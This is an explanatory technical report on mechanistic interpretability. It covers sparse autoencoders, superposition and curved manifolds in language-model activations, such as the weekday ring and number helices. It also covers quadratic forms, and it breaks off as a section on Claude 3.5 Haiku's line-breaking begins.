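# Manifolds and polynomial features in neural network activations: decompositions beyond sparse autoencoders

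## Background: activations, sparse autoencoders, manifolds and quadratic forms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its activations, the numbers it produces as it processes an input. Their most common tool in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sum of a few fixed directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept. Some concepts fit this scheme poorly. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week on a ring, which no single direction can describe. Researchers call such curved shapes manifolds, and several teams have built decompositions based on polynomials or groups of directions to handle them.

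### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector x of d numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The dimension d is 768 in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and several thousand in larger models. Many image models work the same way on patches of an image.

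Most language models are transformers, whose layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each sublayer reads the total, performs a computation on it and adds the result to it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a direction written by one layer remains in the total until a later layer cancels it. An activation from the residual stream is therefore a mixture of contributions from many layers, and interpreting it means separating the mixture into its parts.

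The activation x is a point in d-dimensional space, and the activations for many tokens form a cloud of points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the cloud varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to those already found, up to d directions in total. Researchers first found most of the curved shapes in this literature by plotting activations along the top two or three directions.

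The linear representation hypothesis is the usual account of what the mixture consists of. It holds that an activation is approximately a sum of directions w₁, w₂ and so on, one per concept, each multiplied by the strength aⱼ with which its concept is present:

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero, which is what "sparse" means. The concept itself can depend on the text in a complicated way, since only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the old observation that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". It also gives a reason to expect linearity. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in one step, whereas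 a concept stored nonlinearly would first need decoding. Later evidence supports linearity for many concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists linear representations of places and dates, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Elhage and colleagues had already remarked that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters a good deal for circular representations.

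A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Superposition seems hard to avoid in large models because, as Elhage and colleagues note, they presumably store information about more moderately prominent people than they have neurons.

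Superposition causes interference between concepts, but a network can tolerate it if the concepts are rarely active together. Take three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, then reading along the first direction gives t and reading along either of the others gives −t/2. Replacing negative readings with zero removes these errors, so the plane can represent three concepts accurately, one at a time. If all three are present with equal strength, however, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no concept is present. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in tiny networks trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they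 represented four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment establishes superposition in toy networks, but in trained language models, where nobody has a list of the true concepts to check against, it is mostly an assumption behind recovery methods.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long code z of c numbers (c is usually many times d), and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

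z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + b′

The matrices E and D and the offsets b and b′ come out of training. Each entry zᵢ of the code is a latent. The column Dᵢ of the decoder matrix is that latent's atom, a direction of length one in activation space, and the whole set of atoms is the dictionary. In the simplest design σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Training then minimises

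‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the ℓ1 penalty, puts a price on every active latent. A large λ gives short codes and rougher reconstructions. The atoms have a fixed length because training could otherwise evade the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the atoms to match. The output of the decoder has exactly the form of the linear representation hypothesis, and if the hypothesis is right one may hope that the atoms Dᵢ approximate the concept directions wⱼ.

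The ℓ1 penalty applies to a latent's size as well as its presence, so training pushes the values down even where the right atoms are active. Most later designs try to separate the two. A Gated SAE has one path that decides whether a latent fires and another that sets its value. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch of activations, so a complicated token can use more latents than a plain one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The practical problem at large widths is latents that never fire. According to figures collected by Shi and colleagues, these can make up as much as 90% of a wide dictionary, and an improved TopK recipe reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents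 for GPT-4 activations.

All these designs keep a linear decoder whose atoms are single directions. They also do not establish how the latents relate to concepts, so many researchers prefer the neutral word "latent" to "feature". The person training the SAE chooses the width c, so a dictionary with a million entries is not evidence that the network has a million concepts.

Two well-documented faults illustrate how the gap arises. The first is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more selective ones. For example, a single latent for the apostrophe may be replaced by separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts. The new latents may or may not reflect finer structure in the network. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two underlying features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over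 a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the combined training objective than the best dictionary of two. The objective can therefore favour splitting even when there is no finer structure to find.

Absorption, which is subtler, can occur when one concept appears only together with another, as the word "short" appears only together with "begins with S". Suppose the two have directions w₁ (begins with S) and w₂ (short) at right angles, both with strength one, so that the activation is w₁ for other S-words and w₁ + w₂ for "short". A faithful SAE has the atoms w₁ and w₂ and uses two active latents for "short". Now let the second atom point along w₁ + w₂ instead, and let the encoder turn off the first latent whenever the second fires. The reconstruction is still perfect, but "short" needs only one active latent, which lowers the sparsity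 penalty. The "begins with S" latent no longer fires on "short", and the examples on which it fires most strongly would not reveal this. Chanin and colleagues, who gave the general form of this argument, found such a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. A latent that generally detected S-words well did not fire on "short", and a latent for that particular word carried the information instead.

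Matryoshka SAEs, a variant of BatchTopK SAEs, are designed to reduce absorption. They train nested dictionaries in which the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so general latents cannot omit cases that more specialised latents cover. On the first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B, this cut the measured absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. On board-game models, where the true features are known, Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage over the other variants.

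When a concept has a continuous range of values, splitting has no natural stopping point, and an SAE may cover the range with many latents that each respond to one part of it, a pattern called tiling.

### Manifolds

In this report, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface in activation space that contains the activations for the different values of one concept. The mathematical definition is stricter, and researchers rarely check whether activations meet it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call their own use of the word "partly convention" and "partly hope".

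The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is how many numbers are needed to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because a single angle θ locates a point, and embedding dimension two, because the points (cos θ, sin θ) lie in a plane. A helix has points (cos θ, sin θ, hθ), where h sets how steeply it climbs. Its intrinsic dimension is also one, but its embedding dimension is three. A helix is a natural shape for a quantity that both repeats and increases. The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension two, because a latitude and a longitude locate a point, and embedding dimension three.

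Bhalla and colleagues use these objects to extend the linear representation hypothesis. In their model, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds, the network has a stock of manifolds M₁, M₂ and so on, and an activation is a sum of points from a few of them:

x = Σ mᵢ, where i runs over a small set S of active manifolds and mᵢ is a point on Mᵢ

The old hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, the set of all points twᵢ with t ≥ 0. Choosing a point on the ray means choosing a number tᵢ, so the sum becomes Σ tᵢwᵢ, a sparse sum of fixed directions with nonnegative strengths. If Mᵢ is instead a circle of radius r about the origin, in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂, its contribution is av₁ + bv₂ with a = r cos θ and b = r sin θ. The strengths a and b cannot vary independently, because they always satisfy a² + b² = r².

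Superposition also occurs in this model, when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than d. For example, three circles need six dimensions in total, so in a four-dimensional space their planes have to overlap. Bhalla and colleagues use the model because it is precise enough to prove results about and to build test data from. They do not claim that real networks obey it.

A concept can fail to be a single direction because it is multidimensional or because it is curved, and these are separate properties. If a concept's values fill a patch of a flat plane, it takes two numbers to state a value, but the average of any two values is also a possible value, and two atoms with independent strengths can describe the whole patch. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of only one, but it is curved, so the midpoint between two of its points falls inside the ring, where the concept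 has no values. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for example, a straight path between two of them passes through activations that represent no day.

How strongly a circle counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues note that the circles reported in language models lie in flat two-dimensional subspaces, so they don't count them as failures of linear representation by subspaces. One could even treat cos θ and sin θ as two ordinary linear features, which would formally preserve the hypothesis. This seems right as far as it goes, but a dictionary of single directions cannot record the constraint a² + b² = r², which the two feature values a and b must satisfy to represent a weekday.

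### Quadratic forms

The constraint that defines the circle is a quadratic equation, and this is the simplest reason to look for features among quadratic functions. A quadratic form takes a vector x and a square matrix W and returns the number

xᵀWx = the sum over all i and j of Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The quadratic form xᵀWx multiplies each entry of x by every entry, including itself, and adds up the products, weighted by the entries of W. Because x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of W₁₂ and W₂₁ affects the result. The same holds for every such pair, so we can split each sum evenly and take W to be symmetric.

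What such a function looks like is best seen in two dimensions. Let W have 2 in both diagonal places and a number p in both off-diagonal places, so that the form is 2x₁² + 2p·x₁x₂ + 2x₂². Now turn the axes by 45° and measure positions by s, the distance along one diagonal of the plane, and t, the distance along the other. The cross term disappears:

xᵀWx = (2 + p)s² + (2 − p)t²

The two diagonals are the eigenvectors of W, the directions that W stretches without turning, and the factors 2 + p and 2 − p are its eigenvalues. The level set where the form equals 4 is a circle when p = 0. When p = 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the level set is an ellipse that reaches about 1.15 from the centre along the first diagonal and 2 along the second. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to the shorter axis. The ellipse lengthens as p increases towards 2. At p = 2, the second eigenvalue is zero and the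 level set is two parallel lines, s = 1 and s = −1. When p = 3, the second eigenvalue is negative and the level set is a hyperbola, whose two branches curve away from each other.

The same holds in d dimensions. Every symmetric W has eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and

xᵀWx = λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …

where vᵀx is the length of the projection of x onto v, with its sign. The rank of W is the number of eigenvalues other than zero. A form of rank two looks at two directions in activation space and ignores all the others, which is what makes it possible to plot and inspect in a space of thousands of dimensions. With three eigenvalues that are all positive, the level sets within those three directions are ellipsoids; with mixed signs they are hyperboloids.

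Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, stress that quadratic forms combine differently from ordinary SAE latents. Before its threshold, an SAE latent is a linear function of x, and the sum of two linear functions is another linear function, with a direction between the two. Combining quadratic forms can change the shape of their level sets. The square of one projection, (w₁ᵀx)², has rank one, and its level set is a pair of parallel planes. Adding the square of a second projection gives an ellipse in the plane of w₁ and w₂. Subtracting it instead gives a hyperbola, and the resulting function is positive only where x extends further along w₁ than along w₂. The circle of the previous section needs just one form, (v₁ᵀx)² + (v₂ᵀx)², which equals r² at every point on it. A quadratic form has the same value at x and −x, so it does not distinguish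 a direction from its opposite, and a circle whose centre is displaced within its own plane also needs linear terms. The algebra stays manageable because a quadratic form is a linear function on the lifted space, the space of all the products xᵢxⱼ.

The first two cases are curved structures in language models, the ring of weekdays and the curve along which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The next is a study of Llama 3.1 8B that tests how five kinds of SAE handle such shapes. The remaining cases are methods: bilinear layers, whose weights are equivalent to quadratic forms; bilinear autoencoders, including their results on Qwen 3.5; PolySAE, an SAE with polynomial terms in its decoder; and block-sparse featurizers, which switch groups of directions on and off together.

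## Days of the week on a circle, and why curved representations arise

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the ring of weekdays while looking for features that no collection of single directions can replace. They also found rings for months and years, and showed that changing a ring inside a model changes the model's answers to calendar questions. Researchers have since disputed what the models use the rings for, and several teams have tried to explain why rings form.

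### Irreducible features

Any two unrelated one-dimensional features also form a two-dimensional cloud when plotted together, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector of one or more numbers to some of the possible inputs, and call it active on those inputs. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. If a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), the feature is separable. If b is zero on some fixed fraction of the inputs, where only a varies, the feature is a mixture. Latitude and longitude might be separable, while dog breed, with one direction per breed, is a mixture because only one breed is present at a time. All other features are irreducible.

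A circle with points all the way round is irreducible. Its coordinates cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated but not independent, since the second must be 0 when the first is 1. Rotating the axes gives the same circle, so no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. The circle is also not a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points.

Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores, computed on two-dimensional projections. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent, so a high index means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around a straight line. The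 band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line.

The softer scores matter for weekdays because the formula, applied strictly, would count seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon as a mixture. A line through two corners contains two sevenths of the distribution. The heptagon's mixture index is about 0.29, low enough for it to remain a candidate.

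### Finding the rings with a sparse autoencoder

The search starts from an ordinary SAE. A few atoms could span the plane of a circle, but several would have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expect training to produce many atoms that point to different parts of the circle. With one atom per weekday, neighbouring atoms would be about 51° apart and have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.62.

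Their simplest procedure links every pair of atoms whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. Atoms on opposite sides of a ring point in nearly opposite directions, but a chain of neighbours still connects them. They also used spectral clustering, a standard alternative, while other researchers group atoms by co-activation. For each cluster, they ran the SAE on text with all other atoms switched off, discarded activations where none of the cluster's atoms fired, and projected the partial reconstructions onto their principal components.

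In GPT-2 small, this produced rings for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, it produced rings for days and months. The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present, and the ring's radius changes with that strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

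Engels and colleagues also ranked 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Another way of combining the scores put months at 105th, so the ranking is useful mainly for making a shortlist. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and do not know whether few exist or their method misses them.

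### Changing the day inside the model

A ring in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven intervals give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve intervals give 144 month prompts. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both rings but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as it would get by guessing. Llama and Mistral failed when the same sums were written as modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

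For the intervention, they reduced the activations on the day token to their first five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the number of the day. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation's position in the fitted plane to Thursday's point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. The plane alone carried the information about the new day, since they copied nothing from a run on Thursday. They measured the model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so negative values favour the new answer.

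In the early layers of both models, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is not quite fair. Replacing only those components left the rest of the activation intact, so any other copy of the old day could still influence the answer. The effect disappears around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

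The plane from the SAE cluster also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it gave an average difference of −2.01, against −2.58 for the plane fitted directly to the prompts. But when Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had no effect (0.029). This favours the SAE, whose training data contained no special set of calendar prompts.

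They then moved Mistral's layer 5 activation to a grid of points inside and outside the ring. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that the model uses it to determine the day. They also plotted layer 30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The late phrases lay further towards the next day and the early ones towards the previous day. The positions between the seven days on the ring are therefore meaningful, at least in Mistral.

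### Numbers on a helix

These interventions establish that the models read the starting day from the ring, but not that they add days by rotating the ring, which would be a natural way to use a circle. The best evidence on how language models do such sums comes from studies of addition with ordinary numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. A simple version sends the number a to

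(a, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(πa))

and then maps these coordinates linearly into activation space. The first coordinate gives the size of the number. The next two form a circle with period ten, on which 13 and 23 share a position because they have the same last digit. The last alternates between 1 and −1 and so distinguishes even from odd. A forum version of *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that the straight part fits well for 0 to 99 in the model GPT-J. It breaks sharply at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a separate representation.

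Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which rotates the angle for a by the angle for b. If the angles are α and β, the result has the coordinates

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Adding the two vectors would not do this, since the sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them. The rotation requires multiplying coordinates, which takes a nonlinear step. Their interventions on the helix strongly implicated it in addition and subtraction, and showed that it also matters for integer division, multiplication and modular arithmetic. They then used helices to model the outputs of influential attention heads and of MLPs (the sublayers made of neurons), as well as the inputs to individual neurons, and checked the resulting account with further interventions.

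*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a related structure in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a separate circle for each decimal digit. Rotating a digit by five places on its circle often changed the number to match. Probes (simple models fitted to activations) recovered the digits but not the number's exact value, which would be surprising if the models also encoded that value precisely along a straight line.

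### Weekday sums in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B adds months and weekdays on their own rings. They concluded that it adds ordinary numbers instead. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues look for a small subspace of the activation that holds one variable, such as the starting month. If exchanging that subspace between two prompts changes the answer as expected, the subspace carries the variable. At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP of layer 18, such exchanges worked in over 95% of cases for both the starting month and the interval. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the result became available instead. The ring for the starting month was present throughout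 at the month's own token, but at the last token they could not reliably find a ring for the result until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already computed the sum.

Exchanges between different tasks are more informative. Inserting the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a prompt about months made the model answer February. In the other direction, an activation from "six months after August" made the model complete an addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September but led to different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Even where the model had originally answered wrongly, as with twenty months after October, 63% of interventions produced the correct sum, so these errors seem to arise in the conversion back to a month.

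The circles involved at layer 18 have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whatever the task. Feucht and colleagues traced them to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer's MLP. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas zeroing all the others cut it only to 86%.

These findings are consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, since moving the starting day on its ring would also change the input to a base-ten sum. But they weaken the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that the weekday ring is the unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ring seems to represent the starting day before the sum and the resulting day after it, while circles for numbers seem to perform the addition. The evidence covers only forward additions in one model, and how the model gets from 14 to February remains unexplained.

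### Distance along a concept

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose an explanation for the rings based on distance rather than arithmetic. They treat a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance d between any two. For weekdays, d could be the number of days between two values, counted the shorter way around the week. Each value z has a representation φ(z), a vector of length one.

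Their first assumption is that φ is continuous and gives different values different vectors. For the concepts they consider, it follows that the manifold has the same topology as the concept, so a cycle becomes a closed loop and a timeline becomes a curve with two ends. The loop may still be stretched or bent in any way. A further assumption ties down the spacing. For values that are close together, cosine similarity must depend only on distance:

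cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. Modell and colleagues prove that the length of any path along the manifold is then √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the concept.

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, this is approximately −2g′(0)d² for nearby values. Each small step along the manifold is therefore a fixed multiple of the corresponding step between concept values, and adding up the steps gives the theorem. On a circle of radius one, for example, values separated by an angle d have similarity cos d ≈ 1 − d²/2, so g′(0) = −1/2, the factor is 1, and arc length equals angle.

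The theorem concerns distances along the curve, which can still bend through many dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that it bends because later layers read representations largely through linear maps. A linear map can only read a constant plus multiples of cos θ and sin θ from a flat circle. If the curve also varies in other dimensions, a single linear map can read more functions of the value. When they plotted the weekday and month rings from layer 8 of Mistral 7B in three dimensions, both rose and fell along the third, which the usual two-dimensional plot hides.

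They tested the theory on colours and calendar dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small. To measure distance along a manifold, they connected each point to its nearest neighbours and took the shortest route through the resulting network. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Replacing the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, improved the fit to distances, giving a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The dates gave a correlation of 0.97 on the ordinary circular scale, and the colours gave weaker support.

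These are fairly lenient tests. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the obvious scale had failed, and a flexible enough choice of distance could make the theory fit in many cases. For the text embeddings, they also had to discard all but the first few principal components, even though the others showed clear structure. More fundamentally, the theory assumes the link between similarity and distance, so it cannot explain why a model trained on text would have that link.

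### How word statistics produce sines and cosines

An explanation for this link comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They begin with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from counts of which words appear near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities, the relevant quantity is

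Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ))

which is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. An earlier result by some of the same researchers shows that these models learn the main eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the embedding has enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors is exactly Mᵢⱼ.

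The central assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between i and j along the concept. Karkada and colleagues test this on months, years and US states, but weekdays are the smallest complete example. We number the days j = 0 to 6 and write c(d) for the entry of M for two days that are d apart, where d is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Monday and Wednesday then have the same entry as Saturday and Monday, and each row of M is the previous row shifted by one place.

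Now take a vector whose entry for day j is cos(2πkj/7), where k is a whole number, and multiply it by M. The entry for day j becomes

c(0)cos(2πkj/7) + the sum over g = 1, 2, 3 of c(g)[cos(2πk(j + g)/7) + cos(2πk(j − g)/7)]

The bracket combines the days g places after and before day j, which have equal weight because only the gap matters. By the usual formula for the cosine of a sum, it equals 2cos(2πkg/7)cos(2πkj/7). The whole expression is therefore the original entry times a number that does not depend on j:

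λₖ = c(0) + 2c(1)cos(2πk/7) + 2c(2)cos(4πk/7) + 2c(3)cos(6πk/7)

The cosine vector is thus an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λₖ. The same calculation works for sin(2πkj/7), with the same eigenvalue. For k = 0, the cosine vector is constant and adds the same amount to every day, which PCA subtracts. For k = 1, 2 and 3, there are three pairs of a cosine and a sine, so the seven eigenvectors are complete. After scaling, the first pair gives day j the coordinates

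√(2λ₁/7) · (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

which are the corners of a regular heptagon, in calendar order.

The entries of c determine whether this heptagon accounts for most of the variance. If they halve with each extra day, from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, then λ₁ is about 1.29, λ₂ about 0.48 and λ₃ about 0.36, and the first pair of components accounts for 61% of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components shows the ring. The other four contain faster waves, which would give the ring ripples of the general kind that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions. The calculation uses nothing about language beyond the symmetry, yet it easily yields smooth curves, which is one reason to take seriously the charge that such curves are artefacts.

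A timeline has ends, so its matrix does not wrap around and its waves have non-integer frequencies. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for co-occurrence that decays exponentially with the gap in time. The predicted curve is open and rippled, and plotting any two of its components against each other should give looping Lissajous curves. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia show these curves for years, with kinks around the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. The representations of months and years in Gemma 2 2B also resemble the predictions, as do the main patterns for US states in two dimensions. The formulas generally get the overall size of the waves wrong, partly because the real M has many negative eigenvalues.

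Karkada and colleagues also erased the statistics that should produce the ring, by setting every co-occurrence between two months to its chance level. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, trained on a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months in a circle. The researchers attribute this to the many other words that depend on the season. "Ski", for example, occurs near "December" more often than near "August", so the position of December can be inferred from its relations to other words. In their model, the eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block of month pairs stays 12 by 12 and becomes negligible. In a small test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The proofs apply to word embeddings, and extending the explanation to language models relies on the observed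 resemblance between the two.

### Correlated features in superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach similar shapes from superposition. Overlap between features causes errors in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, but Prieto and colleagues argue that it can be useful when the features are correlated. They trained an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Each word i has a direction wᵢ, and the network reconstructs its presence fᵢ as

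ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + the sum over other words j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum in the middle is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, the estimate for one rises when the other is present, which is often correct. When all the months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, and the negative offset bᵢ suppresses much of the remaining false evidence.

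This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Storing V words separately and filtering out interference requires each direction to have a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to about V. Projecting the data onto its m main components requires a total of only m. A narrow layer, or weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), should therefore favour directions that follow the correlations. Months that are close in the calendar appear together more often, and with 1,000 dimensions their directions formed a ring. A purely linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect), so the overlap between their directions did little harm.

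The ring depends on a shortage of dimensions. On artificial data with twelve cyclically correlated features, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposed pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, it gave each feature its own direction. In the Wikipedia autoencoder, the month ring faded as the middle layer widened, while the Roman numerals kept their order at larger widths.

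This is the clearest disagreement with Karkada and colleagues. In their theory, a word embedding with enough dimensions reproduces M exactly, including the ring and all its ripples, so adding dimensions never removes the ring as long as the month co-occurrences are intact. The predictions differ because the training objectives do. A word embedding has to match co-occurrences, whereas an autoencoder has to recover which words were present, and overlap helps with that only when dimensions are scarce. Language models have neither objective, so it is hard to say which prediction should hold for wider language models.

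Modell and colleagues differ from Karkada and colleagues over spacing. Translation symmetry implies that two years a decade apart are equally similar whether they fall in the 1900s or the 1980s, but the curve in GPT-2 is stretched towards the present. One could place the years unevenly along the underlying timeline, but the exact formulas assume even spacing and would no longer hold. The two accounts also conflict at short range. If similarity falls as e^(−d/σ), where σ sets how fast it decays, the squared distance between nearby points grows in proportion to d, whereas Modell and colleagues require it to grow in proportion to d². Dropping the fastest waves smooths the curve and removes the conflict, which may be why their text embeddings fitted the theory only after projection to a few dimensions.

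Correlations cannot explain every circle, because small networks trained on modular addition learn circles even when all pairs of numbers occur equally often. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, because the network stores values, such as cos θ and sin θ, that its task requires. They trained one such network and another that learned the relative positions of US cities and stored their coordinates. Keeping only the directions that encode these values left accuracy at about 93% or 94% in both networks, and removing those directions reduced it to 3% on addition and 22% on the city task. Circles of this kind should still form in wide networks and with uncorrelated inputs, where neither co-occurrence account predicts them.

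The evidence suggests that the weekday ring comes from word statistics. GPT-2 small has the ring but answers weekday sums no better than chance, and Llama 3.1 8B has a month ring but adds months in base ten, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain either ring. However, Mistral 7B represents "very early" and "very late" on a given day at intermediate positions, which would be expected if the model also stores time as a continuous value.

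## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break lines

Llama 3.1 8B stores months on a ring but seems to do its arithmetic elsewhere. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025) offers a clearer case of a model that computes with a curve. It traces the whole process by which Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line of text.

### The task

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, with a newline character wherever the next word would not fit. A model that predicts such text has to predict the newlines too. But its input is a sequence of token IDs, which don't include the tokens' lengths or the line width.

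In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters. After describing the element with atomic number 13, the text stops at "also called", 42 characters into the current line. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the prompt gives the atomic number as 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far (the count), the line width, the space left and the length of a word it has not yet written.

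To test Haiku, the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line. To find the parts of the model involved in this prediction, they used a crosscoder with ten million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that shares one code across several layers. They also drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each latent raises or lowers the activation of others on a particular prompt.

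### Adding up token lengths

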